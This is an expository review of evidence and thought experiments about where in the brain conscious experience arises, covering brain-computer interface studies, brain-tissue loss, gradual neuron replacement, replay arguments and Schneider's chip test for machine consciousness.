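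On some trials, the researchers made his real hand, the virtual hand or both do the opposite of what he intended. They then asked whether he had caused the movement.

| Virtual hand | Real hand | He said he caused it |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | As intended | 100% |
| Opposite | As intended | 69% |
| As intended | Opposite | 52% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 8% |

The computer had decoded his intention in all four conditions, so the device was involved each time. But the feedback that reached his brain varied, and his sense of agency varied with it. This makes it more likely that the feeling arises when the brain compares what the person intended with what they see and feel afterward. Evans, Gale and colleagues had also found that mismatched feedback reduces the sense of agency in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015).

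Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, reanalysed the trials in which only one hand did what the man intended. The timing of a slow rhythm in his motor cortex, about a quarter of a second before the movement, helped predict whether he would say he had caused it. Scalp recordings from healthy people linked similar rhythms to changes in communication between motor areas and the parietal, temporal and prefrontal cortex. The sense of agency therefore probably depends on a wide network, not on the motor cortex alone.

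A device can also act on a person's brain signals without the person feeling in control. Nancy Smith, who was paralysed in a car crash, played simple tunes by imagining pressing piano keys. She said, "It felt like the keys just automatically hit themselves". Some of her electrodes were in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps plan actions, and her BCI could detect her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to.

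#### When the intention is felt

Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, asked the man from Serino's experiment when he felt the intention to move. He watched a dot circle a clock face, closed his hand whenever he liked, and afterwards said where the dot had been when he felt the intention. On some trials the researchers blocked the movement, so he had the intention but his hand stayed still.

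On those trials, activity in his motor cortex began to rise an average of 14 milliseconds after the moment he reported, give or take about 120 milliseconds. In earlier recordings, neurons in frontal areas changed their activity up to 1.5 seconds before people felt an intention. The motor cortex could therefore be closer to the experience of intending, while the frontal areas help bring it about.

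However, he typically thought that his hand movements and a sound that followed them had happened about half a second earlier than they did. If he made the same mistake about his intentions, the activity in the motor cortex began well before he felt them. He also reported intentions about 200 milliseconds earlier when the researchers blocked the movement, so his judgement of when he had intended to move depended partly on what happened next. Noel and colleagues stress that their results come from one experienced BCI user and show only a correlation.

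Nothing in these experiments suggests that experience extends into the device, because the brain's own activity can explain everything the users reported. The man still felt an intention when his hand did not move, and his sense of agency followed the feedback his brain received. A feeling can be about a robotic arm without arising there, just as people whose touch cortex is stimulated feel a touch on the hand although the feeling arises in the brain. The experiments don't rule out experience in the device, because they didn't test for it.

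### Losing tissue without replacing it

If a person remains conscious after losing a piece of brain tissue and getting no substitute, neither the tissue nor any function that only it could perform is necessary for consciousness. This can be stronger evidence than replacing the tissue with a device, because the function the device takes over may still be necessary.

The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but a person can live without it. Genetic Literacy Project's *Detecting consciousness* describes a 24-year-old woman in China who went to hospital in 2014 after a month of dizziness and vomiting. Scans showed that she had no cerebellum. She had never been able to walk steadily, but she hadn't known that it was missing.

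People born without a cerebellum are conscious, though their brains might have developed other circuits to do its work. Adults who lose most of their cerebellum after their brains have developed normally also remain conscious. Together, these cases make it very unlikely that consciousness needs the cerebellum, either while the brain is developing or afterwards.

Supporters of IIT explain this by the cerebellum's wiring. Its neurons form chains that pass signals mostly in one direction, with little communication between chains, so the cerebellum as a whole is poorly integrated. Global neuronal workspace theory can also explain these cases, because the cerebellum is not part of its proposed network. Theories that base consciousness on something all neurons share have more trouble. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, for example, link consciousness to quantum effects in microtubules, filaments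 that form part of a cell's skeleton. They need another explanation for why losing so many neurons in the cerebellum makes no difference to consciousness, since those neurons have microtubules too.

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire cerebral hemisphere, usually in a child with severe epilepsy that drugs cannot control. These patients are still conscious after the operation. They lose sight in the opposite half of the visual field and much of the fine control of the opposite hand, but many can walk and hold a conversation. If the operation is on the left side and the child is young enough, language often develops on the right.

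Therefore, no area that exists in only one hemisphere can be necessary for consciousness in general, at least in people whose brains have had a chance to adapt. The missing hemisphere may still have been part of the person's experience before the operation, since each hemisphere might be able to support consciousness alone even though both normally contribute. The loss of half the visual field suggests that they contribute different things.

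In many of these operations, the surgeon cuts the hemisphere's connections but leaves much of it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient cannot report anything that happens in the disconnected tissue. Their testimony shows that the connected hemisphere is enough for the experiences they describe, but not whether the disconnected one has any experience.

Loss of brain tissue is less informative when people cannot do without that tissue. Damage to the primary visual cortex (V1) removes most sight from the matching part of the visual field, which could mean that seeing requires V1 itself or only the function V1 performs. A device that performed the same function would help distinguish these possibilities, but nobody has built one.

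## Thought experiments on replacing neurons one by one

Philosophers have asked what would happen to a person's experience if a surgeon replaced the neurons in a living brain with electronic ones, one at a time. Most wanted to know whether experience depends on what the brain is made of, not where in the brain experience arises. But anyone who hopes to locate experience by replacing brain areas also has to take a position on whether the material matters, because that affects whether experience should survive the replacement.

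### The scenario and its three outcomes

The scenario comes from a dispute about computers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program could never be enough for thinking, because a thinking machine would need internal causal powers equivalent to those of a brain. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied in *The ‘causal power’ of machines* (1980) by imagining microchips that gradually replace the neurons in someone's brain. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so the causal relations stay the same and only the biological material disappears.

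The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) describes the procedure in more detail in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. The first chip has sensors that pick up the electrical and chemical signals arriving at the neuron it replaces. It calculates what signals the neuron would have sent and sends them. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, the chips can communicate digitally, so only those at the edge of the replaced region need to exchange biological signals with neurons. If glia, the brain's supporting cells, affect the signals, chips replace them too. The person talks and behaves normally throughout, because every remaining neuron receives the same signals it would have received without the chips.

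In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) lists three possible outcomes if a surgeon replaced a brain's neurons one by one. Experience could persist throughout, fade gradually until it disappeared with the last neuron, or stop suddenly once the surgeon had replaced enough neurons.

According to *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (Özkural, 2018), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected conscious experience to persist as neurons are replaced one by one. Searle considered several outcomes in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, including slow paralysis. In another, the patient's experience shrinks to nothing while their behaviour stays the same. When shown a red object, the patient wants to cry out that they are going blind but instead hears their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

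Searle allowed that something other than neurons might produce experience. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that any other conscious system would need causal powers at least equivalent to the brain's. He denied that running the right program would be enough to give a system those powers.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers argues that experience would persist through the replacement, including what philosophers call "qualia," the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. He assumes the opposite and tries to show that this assumption has implausible consequences.

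1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of someone's brain, with the same functional organisation, has no experience at all.
2. A series of intermediate brains connects the person to the duplicate. Each contains slightly more silicon than the one before, and all of them have the same functional organisation.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience must either stop suddenly or fade.
4. A sudden stop is implausible. Replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, would wipe out a whole field of experience, and no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
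5. Fading is implausible too. Someone in the middle of the series would be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything they were experiencing.
6. So the duplicate probably does have experience.

Chalmers calls the person midway through the replacement Joe. At a basketball game, Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, but he sees only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise, although he hears only a distant rumble. In ordinary cases of fading, such as falling asleep, people's ability to notice and describe things fades along with their experience.

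Searle's patient, unlike Joe, knows the truth but cannot express it. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could hold this extra knowledge. The remaining neurons do exactly what they did before, and Searle would be unlikely to say that the chips produce the patient's horror. The thought "I'm going blind" would have to occur without any change in how the brain works.

Chalmers concludes that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same functional organisation, described in fine enough detail, has the same kind of experience. He calls this principle organisational invariance. A description of functional organisation specifies the number of parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of a brain is probably detailed enough.

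The principle is about material, and it would hold whether visual experience arose in V1, in the prefrontal cortex or across the whole brain. Chalmers offers the argument as a reason to find the principle plausible, not as a proof. He also limits it to what can happen under the actual laws of nature, so it does not show that experience simply is functional organisation. The argument is still used against the view that consciousness requires biological tissue, for example in *Can artificial systems become conscious?*.

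### Whether Joe could be so wrong

People can be badly mistaken about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind because of brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that the damage has also impaired how these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. According to Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Ned Block rejects this answer. Joe's ability to examine his own experience is failing completely, and it is natural to call that a malfunction. Chalmers can deny this only by assuming that a brain with normal functional organisation is healthy, which critics of functionalism would dispute.

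Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, objects that gradual replacement may be the kind of situation in which introspection fails. The procedure guarantees that the person will report the same experiences whether or not they still have them. Chalmers relies on the generalisation that rational people are roughly right about their current experience, rather than directly on Joe's reports. But all the evidence for that generalisation comes from people whose brains contain no chips, so it only weakly supports a claim about Joe.

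The generalisation also depends on where experience arises. If recurrent processing theory is right, seeing does not require the frontal areas that help people judge what they see. Mogensen points out that people's judgements could then fail to match their experience, even in a healthy brain. Chalmers's argument is easier to accept if experience and the ability to report it depend on the same brain-wide process, as global neuronal workspace theory proposes.

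#### Vague boundaries

Mogensen agrees that it would be bizarre for Joe to be clearly conscious yet badly mistaken about his experience, but argues that this situation need never arise. Suppose an experience is a particular pattern of activity across the brain, and it has to be *brain* activity, much as water has to be H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it still counts as brain activity. No exact number of chips turns a brain into something else. For someone in the middle of the series, it is therefore indeterminate whether they are having the original experience, but they are definitely not having a dimmer one.

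Some philosophers believe that every vague term has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. If they are right, experience would stop suddenly at some point in the series. Mogensen thinks even this is less strange than Chalmers suggests. If someone writes "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until the pen no longer leaves a sentence on the page. Similarly, the physical basis of an experience might deteriorate while the scene the experience represents stays vivid to the end.

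This reply requires that it can be indeterminate whether someone is conscious, which Chalmers and Searle both reject. It also requires holism, the view that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. Mogensen is confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but undecided about holism. The reply therefore shows how someone who believes consciousness is biological could consistently deny that replacing neurons would produce someone like Joe, but it doesn't show that this belief is true.

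### Dancing qualia

Even if a silicon brain has experiences, they might differ from the original person's. An apple that looks red to the person might look blue to the duplicate. The fading argument does not rule this out, because people in the middle of the series could see intermediate colours without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences were.

Chalmers uses a different argument against this possibility. Suppose that the apple looks red to the person and blue to the duplicate, and that the surgeon replaces the brain a tenth at a time. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least one replacement must make a noticeable difference. The surgeon could build a silicon copy of the circuit that this replacement affects and install it beside the natural circuit, with a switch that controls which of them influences the rest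 of the brain.

If the surgeon flips the switch while the person looks at the apple, their experience should change from red to blue. Flipping it back and forth should make the colours alternate, or "dance". But both circuits have the same effects on the rest of the brain, so the person keeps talking about a red apple and shows no surprise. Chalmers thinks that someone who is rational and paying attention would notice such a large and sudden change. He concludes that the natural and silicon circuits must produce the same experience.

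Chalmers keeps the replaced part small so that nobody can say flipping the switch creates a new person. If colour experience depends mostly on a small area of visual cortex, he adds, the switch could control that area alone. He cannot exclude the possibility that two circuits produce shades too similar to tell apart, or that colours change only where the person is not attending, but he regards both possibilities as arbitrary.

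He also warns that if what neurons are made of affects experience, everyone's experience of colour might already be switching back and forth, because the molecules in our neurons change all the time. A biological theorist can reasonably reply that a neuron is still a neuron after its molecules are replaced, whereas the surgeon replaces it with something quite different.

#### A change of experience and an experience of change

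The best-developed objection to the dancing argument comes from van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let’s Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers’ Dancing Qualia Argument*. In their version, the switch connects a man called Bob either to his own visual cortex or to a silicon copy. They accept that Bob's experience may change when the switch flips, but argue that it can change without his experiencing the change. To notice the difference, he would have to compare the blue he sees now with the red he saw a moment ago.

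Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that he could not make this comparison. They propose that people remember a colour by reactivating some of the mechanisms with which they saw it. If those mechanisms are in the visual cortex, then Bob with the silicon cortex both sees the apple as blue and remembers it as blue, so from his point of view it has never changed colour. His physical state is also the same as it would have been if the silicon cortex had always been connected, in which case there would have been no change to notice.

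This explains well why Bob says nothing, and it removes much of the absurdity that Chalmers relies on. The explanation works less well if colour memory depends on tissue outside the switched area, because Bob might then see blue while remembering red and still be unable to notice the mismatch. So the strength of the objection depends partly on where colour experience and colour memory arise. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two.

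### Whether a neuron can have a functional equivalent

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that a chip can do everything a neuron does that matters to the rest of the brain. The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts this. As Schwitzgebel summarises her case, a neuron's behaviour depends on many biological details besides the spikes it sends and receives:

- The lengths of its branches affect how quickly signals arrive, and small differences in timing can have large consequences.
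- Its membrane contains tens of thousands of ion channels, which differ in their sensitivity to various chemicals.
- Nitric oxide, a gas that acts as a signal in the brain, passes straight through the membrane and affects structures inside the cell.
- Blood flow matters, including which chemicals the blood carries.
- Many changes build up inside the cell without affecting its spikes until later.

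A chip would have to reproduce the effects of all this, and Schwitzgebel concludes that probably only another biological neuron could. Mogensen cites Cao, along with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's essay "Mind, matter, and metabolism", to support the view that the laws of nature may sharply limit which materials can have a conscious brain's functional organisation.

Chalmers replies to such objections that if silicon cannot reproduce what neurons do, then no silicon brain has the same functional organisation as a human one, so his principle does not apply to silicon. This reply protects the principle but makes it much less useful for interpreting implants, because a real device would probably match the neurons only approximately. The model behind the hippocampal memory prosthesis, for instance, leaves out most of the neurons' chemistry. Brains tolerate small disturbances, such as the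 death of a few cells, so an approximate replacement might still preserve experience. But neither of Chalmers's arguments shows that it would, because both require an exact match.

#### The view that consciousness requires life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Evan Thompson raise a different biological objection. They argue that consciousness requires autopoiesis, the process by which living things continually produce their own parts and maintain a boundary with their surroundings. A chip that sent all the right signals would still not be alive in this sense. They could therefore accept that a perfect functional copy of a brain is possible but deny that it would be conscious.

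Schwitzgebel replies that supporters of this view describe an attractive link between life and mind but do not explain in depth why something must produce itself to be conscious. He adds that a robot could meet a minimal standard of autopoiesis by finding its own energy, detecting faults and making replacement parts. But it would not rebuild itself chemically from moment to moment, as a cell does.

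He also doubts that consciousness requires the exact biology found on Earth. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and it would be a suspicious coincidence if only creatures with neurons like ours were conscious. This is a reason to expect that consciousness can arise in more than one material, but it does not show that silicon is suitable, since alien brains might all share some feature that chips lack.

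### When the person being replaced believes IIT

Under integrated information theory, experience could fade while behaviour stays the same. The theory measures a system's consciousness by its amount of integrated information, written Φ (phi). Two systems can turn the same inputs into the same outputs yet have very different values of Φ. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, note that the theory allows for unconscious systems that do everything we do.

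A network with feedback loops and a Φ above zero can behave in the same way as a larger network that has no loops and a Φ of zero. Tononi and Koch believe that an ordinary digital computer would have very low Φ even if it simulated a human brain perfectly, because each of its transistors depends on only a few others.

Shanahan adapts the replacement scenario to this claim. Tiny robots in the brain send each neuron's inputs to an external computer, which simulates the neuron and sends the result back. As neighbouring neurons move to the computer, the connections between them move too, so the brain gradually loses its physical feedback loops. Shanahan infers that, on Tononi and Koch's view, Φ would gradually fade, and consciousness with it. The loss of physical connections matters because IIT does not rule out consciousness in silicon, and chips that kept the brain's physical pattern of connections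 might keep a high Φ.

The patient in Shanahan's story is Giulio Tononi, who does not know about the procedure. Afterwards "Twin Tononi" still defends IIT, insists that he is conscious, and says that a simulated brain would feel nothing. Then somebody shows him a scan proving that his brain is a simulation. He can reject the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up his claim about simulations. Rejecting the scan would be unreasonable, and Shanahan thinks he would not deny his own consciousness, since Tononi and Koch treat it as the one thing a person can be certain of. So Twin Tononi would have to abandon his objection to functionalism, and the original Tononi would have to say that his twin was wrong to do so.

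Shanahan then supposes that the procedure is reversible. Experimenters turn Tononi into his twin, torture the twin, and restore the biological brain. According to IIT, the twin felt nothing, but Tononi will remember agony. Shanahan asks whether Tononi would go through it again for $10,000 if the experimenters erased the memory before restoring his neurons. If Tononi believed the theory, he should readily agree, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would.

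A refusal would be weak evidence against IIT, because people can find it hard to act on a theory they believe, and even slight doubt about it would be a good reason to turn down torture. The problem about self-knowledge is more serious. Tononi's claim to be conscious is not based on a measurement of his own Φ. The processes that lead him to make it have exact functional counterparts in his twin, whose claim is false according to IIT, so it is unclear why Tononi's claim should count as knowledge. Any theory that allows unconscious functional duplicates faces this difficulty, including theories on which consciousness requires living tissue.

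### Replacing only the area for colour

Replacing a single area connects these arguments to the question of where experience arises. Suppose that colour experience arises in V4, a later visual area, and that surgeons replace all of a woman's V4 with an exact functional equivalent, leaving the rest of her brain alone. The replacement sends the same signals as the original, so she can still name colours, match clothes and spot ripe fruit. The main views differ about what she experiences.

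| View | Colour experience | What she says |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Unchanged | Colours look the same |
| IIT, with V4 simulated on an ordinary computer | Lost or greatly altered | Colours look the same |
| IIT, with hardware that copies V4's physical connections | Possibly unchanged | Colours look the same |
| Experience requires living tissue, and each area makes its own contribution | Lost | Colours look the same |
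| Experience requires living tissue, but belongs to the brain's activity as a whole | Probably unchanged | Colours look the same |

The functionalist prediction is safest if the replacement copies V4 neuron by neuron. A device that produced V4's outputs from its inputs by a different internal method would have a different fine-grained organisation. Chalmers allows that matching a coarser organisation might be enough, as long as that organisation determines how the person would behave in every situation. Other functionalists could require more detail.

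According to IIT, experience belongs to the set of connected parts with the highest Φ. If an ordinary computer took over V4, the woman's remaining neurons would probably form a slightly smaller set that excluded the computer. She would then lose whatever V4 had contributed to her experience, and the rest would stay much the same. This is closer to Searle's picture, in which experience shrinks, than to Joe's case, in which all experience dims.

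The last row of the table follows from Mogensen's holism, which he tests by imagining chips in place of all the neurons that encode visual information. If the brain's overall pattern of activity still counts as brain activity, the whole original experience occurs, including its visual part. V4 is a small fraction of the brain, so replacing it should make little difference. Oddly, a theory that ties experience to living tissue would then imply that silicon could contribute to the experience of colour if enough living tissue surrounded it.

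If Searle's story is right, the woman would realise that her colours had gone but be unable to say so. If Cao is right that chips cannot match neurons, an exact replacement is impossible, and any replacement that could actually be made might change both her experience and her reports.

If V4 is only a relay and colour experience arises somewhere else, supporters of every view in the table would predict that nothing changes, as long as the artificial V4 sends the right signals to that other area. Supporters of IIT, and those who think each living area makes its own contribution, would therefore conclude from a loss of experience that the replaced area was part of the site. Functionalists think an exact replacement preserves experience wherever the site is, so on their view replacement could never reveal it. The woman says the same thing in every row, so her reports alone would not show which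 prediction was correct, although some researchers have proposed tests with real artificial parts.

### Replaying the activity of a whole brain

The replacement scenario keeps the brain's causal relations and removes its biological material. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) instead keep the neurons and their activity but remove the neurons' influence on one another. They adapt the idea from Arnold Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain", updating it with modern laboratory techniques, to question the common assumption that consciousness arises from neurons firing.

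A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a machine records every spike in every neuron of her brain. The experiment then has three steps.

**Replay.** The researchers play the recording back into the same neurons by voltage clamping, in which an amplifier measures a neuron's voltage and injects whatever current will keep it at a chosen value. Every neuron fires exactly as before, and the woman presses the button again. But no neuron causes another to fire, because the amplifiers control them all. If she does not see green this time, firing alone is not enough to produce the experience.

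**Disconnection.** The second change is aimed at anyone who thinks she does see green. The researchers use light to block all the synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another. The machine was already overriding the signals that crossed them, so the firing stays the same. If her experience now disappears, it must have depended on something at the synapses other than their effect on firing.

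**Scattering.** Surgeons next cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive and continue the replay, first with the tissue in its usual place and then outside her head. If she still sees green, they can make further cuts until every neuron is separate and far from the others. Someone who has accepted every step must conclude that scattered cells, with no influence on one another, together see a green light.

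Most people will want to reject that conclusion, but it is less obvious which step of the argument to reject. Gidon and colleagues think that several theories give no clear reason to reject any of them. They argue, for example, that if feedback matters in recurrent processing theory only because it makes certain neurons fire, a replay can produce the same firing without feedback. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field give a reason to reject the step in which surgeons move the tissue, because this changes the field. Under IIT, the argument fails at the replay, because consciousness depends on how neurons can affect one another.

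The argument matters for location because researchers often describe the neural correlate of an experience as activity in a certain place. If firing alone were enough for the experience, the place would hardly matter, since the same firing could occur in pieces spread around the world. If interaction is necessary, researchers looking for the correlate would have to find out which neurons were affecting which others, as well as which were active.

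Gidon and colleagues infer that, if seeing requires neurons to influence one another, visual prostheses might eventually weaken the experience as their electrodes control more and more of the visual cortex. Present implants are a long way from that limit because they trigger activity at a few points and leave the rest of the brain free to respond.

#### A simulation with five neurons

In the replay, the machine forces every neuron to fire, so one could object that the brain is no longer working normally. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), by the same group, removed this objection. It simulated a "visual cortex" of five neurons that received signals from two input nodes. Green light switched on both nodes and made all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switched on only one node, and only one neuron fired.

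The researchers recorded the response to green and replayed it with a simulated voltage clamp, which injects current only when a neuron departs from the recording. When they showed red during the replay, the clamp supplied the missing input, and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. When they showed green, the neurons already matched the recording, so the clamp stayed on but injected no current, and the neurons affected one another just as they would have without it.

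This result is a problem for computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Which computation a system performs depends partly on what it would have done with other inputs. With the clamp on, the network can no longer respond differently to red, so it is arguably no longer computing colour. If consciousness depends on that computation, switching on the clamp could alter or end an experience without changing anything that happens in the brain.

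The simulation of five neurons makes the argument concrete, but the conclusion depends on reasoning about what a computation is. Nobody supposes that five simulated neurons see green, so readers can substitute any computation they think is enough for consciousness.

#### A functionalist's reply

Chalmers defines functional organisation by how each part's state depends on the states of the others. During a full replay, each neuron's state depends on the recording instead, so the replayed brain has a different functional organisation, and his principle does not imply that it is conscious. A functionalist can therefore reject the first step of the original replay argument, as supporters of IIT do, and need not accept scattered consciousness. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory can give a similar answer, because in a replay no process uses the information that the brain is supposed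 to be broadcasting.

The idle clamp is harder for functionalists to answer. They could accept that experience depends partly on what a brain would have done in other circumstances. IIT has the same consequence, and its supporters are comfortable with it because they think consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it is doing. But functionalists usually see experience as part of what the brain does, so this is a larger concession for them.

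A better reply is to treat the clamp's current as one more input to the brain. Each neuron still responds to input by the same rule as before, whether the input comes from another neuron or an electrode. When the light is green, the current is zero, the neurons drive one another as usual, and the experience should be the same. The clamp would have interfered if the light had been red, but that is a fact about the clamp and the brain together. The 2025 paper rejects this reply, arguing that the clamp must be part of the computation because it makes some of the network's states unreachable.

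To defend the reply, a functionalist needs a principled way to decide which parts belong to the system that has the experience and which only supply its inputs. The same question arises for a real implant that records from the visual cortex and adjusts its stimulation in response.

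## Proposed tests in which a person reports on an artificial part of the brain

Connecting an artificial part to someone's brain and asking what they notice might show whether the part belongs to the system that has an experience or only supplies it with signals. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe have each proposed such a test. Both want to know whether machines can be conscious, but their tests also bear on where in the brain experience arises. Nobody can carry out either test yet.

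### Schneider's chip test

Schneider (2016) imagines a clinic in 2045 that replaces parts of ageing brains with microchips. The patient stays awake while surgeons replace a part responsible for some aspect of consciousness. If part of the patient's visual field disappears, the patient will probably notice, and this would be a sign that the chip is "the wrong stuff".

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, set out the procedure in more detail, drawing on Schneider's 2019 book *Artificial You*:

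1. Doctors temporarily suppress activity in one small region of the brain.
2. A chip picks up the signals that would have entered the region, does the region's work and sends signals on to the rest of the brain.
3. The person introspects, meaning that they attend to their own experience, and judges whether any of it has gone.
4. If they notice a loss, they report it and the doctors stop. If they notice nothing, the doctors move on to the next region.

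Each brain region that a chip replaces has to be smaller than anything that a theory under consideration treats as the basis of consciousness. Any loss of conscious experience should then appear gradually, while the person can still notice it. The test succeeds completely if chips eventually replace the whole brain and the person never notices such a loss.

Schneider (2017) calls whether silicon can be conscious an important open question, and hopes that a superintelligent AI would be conscious because it might then respect people as fellow conscious beings. Her doubt rests partly on chemistry. Carbon forms far more compounds than silicon does, which is why astrobiologists think it is better suited to life. *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future* (Schneider and Mandik, 2018) suggests that a chemical difference that matters for life might also matter for consciousness. The question would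 be urgent for anyone planning to move their mind onto chips, since doing so might kill them.

#### What a pass and a failure would mean

According to Schneider, a pass would show only that machines could be conscious in principle. In a talk about the book *Artificial You*, Schneider explains that a machine made of the successful chips might still lack the right design. A conscious machine might need counterparts of the human brain's working memory, attention and brainstem.

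A single failure would show very little, because the chip might have a loose connection or its designers might have left out something important. Schneider would blame the material only after years of failures. In the talk she suggests ten years of attempts with silicon, carbon nanotubes and other materials, and says that repeated failure would be strong evidence that machines made of those materials are not conscious. Schneider and Mandik are more cautious, saying that even a long run of failures would provide only "some evidence". The cautious version is easier to defend, because engineers have worked on visual prostheses since the 1960s and can still produce only dots, lines and a few letters, and nobody takes this as evidence about whether silicon can support consciousness.

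Someone could also build a chip to deceive, by having it signal to the rest of the brain that nothing was missing when the experience had gone. Udell and Schwitzgebel report that Schneider thinks such "sham" chips are unlikely and would be difficult to make. Schneider and Mandik accept that some unconscious systems might pass the test this way. But they doubt that a doctored chip would be a true functional copy of the tissue, because it would have to block signals that something was missing, which conscious tissue does not need to do.

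#### What the chip test could show about location

Cochlear implants have already passed something like the chip test. Their electronics do the work of the hair cells in the inner ear, and the user hears. Nobody concludes that the electronics are conscious, because the experience of hearing does not arise in hair cells. A chip that replaced V1 might pass the test for the same reason, if V1 only prepares signals for a later area.

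A pass is therefore evidence about whether silicon can support conscious experience only if the experience arises in the region that the chip replaces. Schneider assumes it does when she has the surgeons choose a part responsible for some aspect of consciousness, so they must know where the experience arises before the test starts. A failure wouldn't show them where it arises, because a faulty chip in the optic nerve could also remove part of the visual field.

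A pattern of results across many regions would be more informative. Suppose chips worked well in most of the brain but always failed in a few areas, even though recordings showed that those areas were no harder to copy than the rest. One explanation would be that experience arises in those areas and silicon cannot support it. But the test could locate experience this way only if experience depends on the material. If chips worked everywhere, the person's reports would be the same whether a chip replaced a site of experience or an area that only relays signals.

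### The audience problem

Udell and Schwitzgebel's main objection is that the chip test has no natural audience. Optimists about machine consciousness don't need the test, because they already believe that a person with a fully artificial brain that worked properly would be conscious. Sceptics do need a test, but they worry that silicon could copy the brain's information processing well enough to fool everyone without producing any experience. That worry gives them a reason to distrust this test too, since the person might report normal experience even if the chip produced none.

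A person who has gone through the whole procedure has the same brain as someone whose brain the surgeons replaced all at once. If that person says "I'm still conscious", a sceptic will not believe it. Yet the test depends on the sceptic believing the same statement from someone with 50 or 90 per cent of the chips. Schneider would have to explain why reports are trustworthy during the replacement but not at the end.

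Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that no theory of introspection provides this explanation. Some philosophers hold that real introspection cannot be wrong about whether an experience is present, because the judgement contains the experience it is about. On that view, an unconscious person with a silicon brain only appears to introspect. A sceptic then has to ask whether people partway through the procedure are really introspecting.

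Other philosophers regard introspection as an ordinary process that gathers information about the mind and sometimes makes mistakes. If so, it might make mistakes in a brain that is partly silicon. Replacing the brain slowly would not prevent this, because people can gradually fall into error without noticing. The test would be more reliable if any loss of conscious experience were certain to come early, while the brain was still mostly biological, but Udell and Schwitzgebel see no reason to assume this.

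They illustrate the problem with an imaginary brain that contains an introspection module. To determine whether an experience is present, the module sends query signals to regions A, B and C and receives their responses. Region B normally hosts the experience of thirst. Doctors suppress B with a magnetic field and connect a chip that receives B's inputs and produces B's outputs.

When the module next queries B, the chip returns much the same signal as the living tissue would have. The person concludes, "Yes I'm still feeling thirsty", and as far as they can tell, the judgement is careful and accurate. But they would reach it whether or not the chip supported any feeling of thirst. If the report is false, it is because the chip copies the region well, not because anyone designed it to deceive them.

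Udell and Schwitzgebel call the module a cartoon and do not think the brain contains one. They argue that the same problem arises on any realistic account in which judging an experience depends on signals from the brain regions involved in it. Chalmers treats this sort of mistake as implausible in his fading qualia argument, but anyone persuaded by that argument already has a reason to think an exact silicon copy would be conscious.

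#### A reply on Schneider's behalf

The best reply is to deny that the chip would send the same signals. Schneider and Mandik consider it an open question whether silicon can do everything brain tissue does. They suggest that a silicon part's inability to support experience would itself be a difference in how the part works, and that other brain areas would register this difference as they do after brain damage.

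Blindsight gives this reply some support. GY could detect moving objects in his blind field but knew that he saw nothing there. Someone can therefore notice that an experience is missing while much of the processing continues.

The reply also gives a reason to trust early reports more than late ones. When doctors have replaced only part of the visual cortex, the areas the person uses to judge their experience are still alive and working normally. Doctors could keep those areas intact for as long as possible by replacing sensory areas first.

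However, losing V1 changed the signals throughout GY's visual system, and engineers would design a chip to prevent such changes. Schneider and Mandik also mention blind people who deny that they are blind. These people notice nothing wrong, but their odd behaviour reveals their blindness, whereas a person with a good chip would behave normally.

How much such a test can show depends on how the engineers make the chip. If they programmed it from a theory of what the region does, they might leave out some unknown effect of experience on the region's output, and the person might notice. They could instead fit a model to recordings of the region's inputs and outputs, as the designers of the hippocampal memory prosthesis did with CA3 and CA1. A good enough model would reproduce the effect without anyone knowing it was there, so the more accurate the model, the less passing the test would show.

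#### What value the test keeps

Udell and Schwitzgebel still see a more modest use for the procedure. Suppose a company copied a whole brain at once and the copy behaved like the original. The copy might work very differently inside, for example by using one-way processing where the brain uses feedback, and this would be hard to detect from outside. Replacing the brain piece by piece could reveal the difference, because each new part has to exchange the right signals with its living neighbours.

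The test would help people who think consciousness depends on the brain's organisation at an intermediate scale, coarser than single molecules but finer than outward behaviour. Udell and Schwitzgebel give supporters of IIT as an example. For them, a pass could only be a first check, because their theory also requires the right physical connections inside each chip. The test would therefore help only a small group, whom Schwitzgebel describes in a 2021 blog post about the article as theorists whose doubts are "of exactly the right sort".

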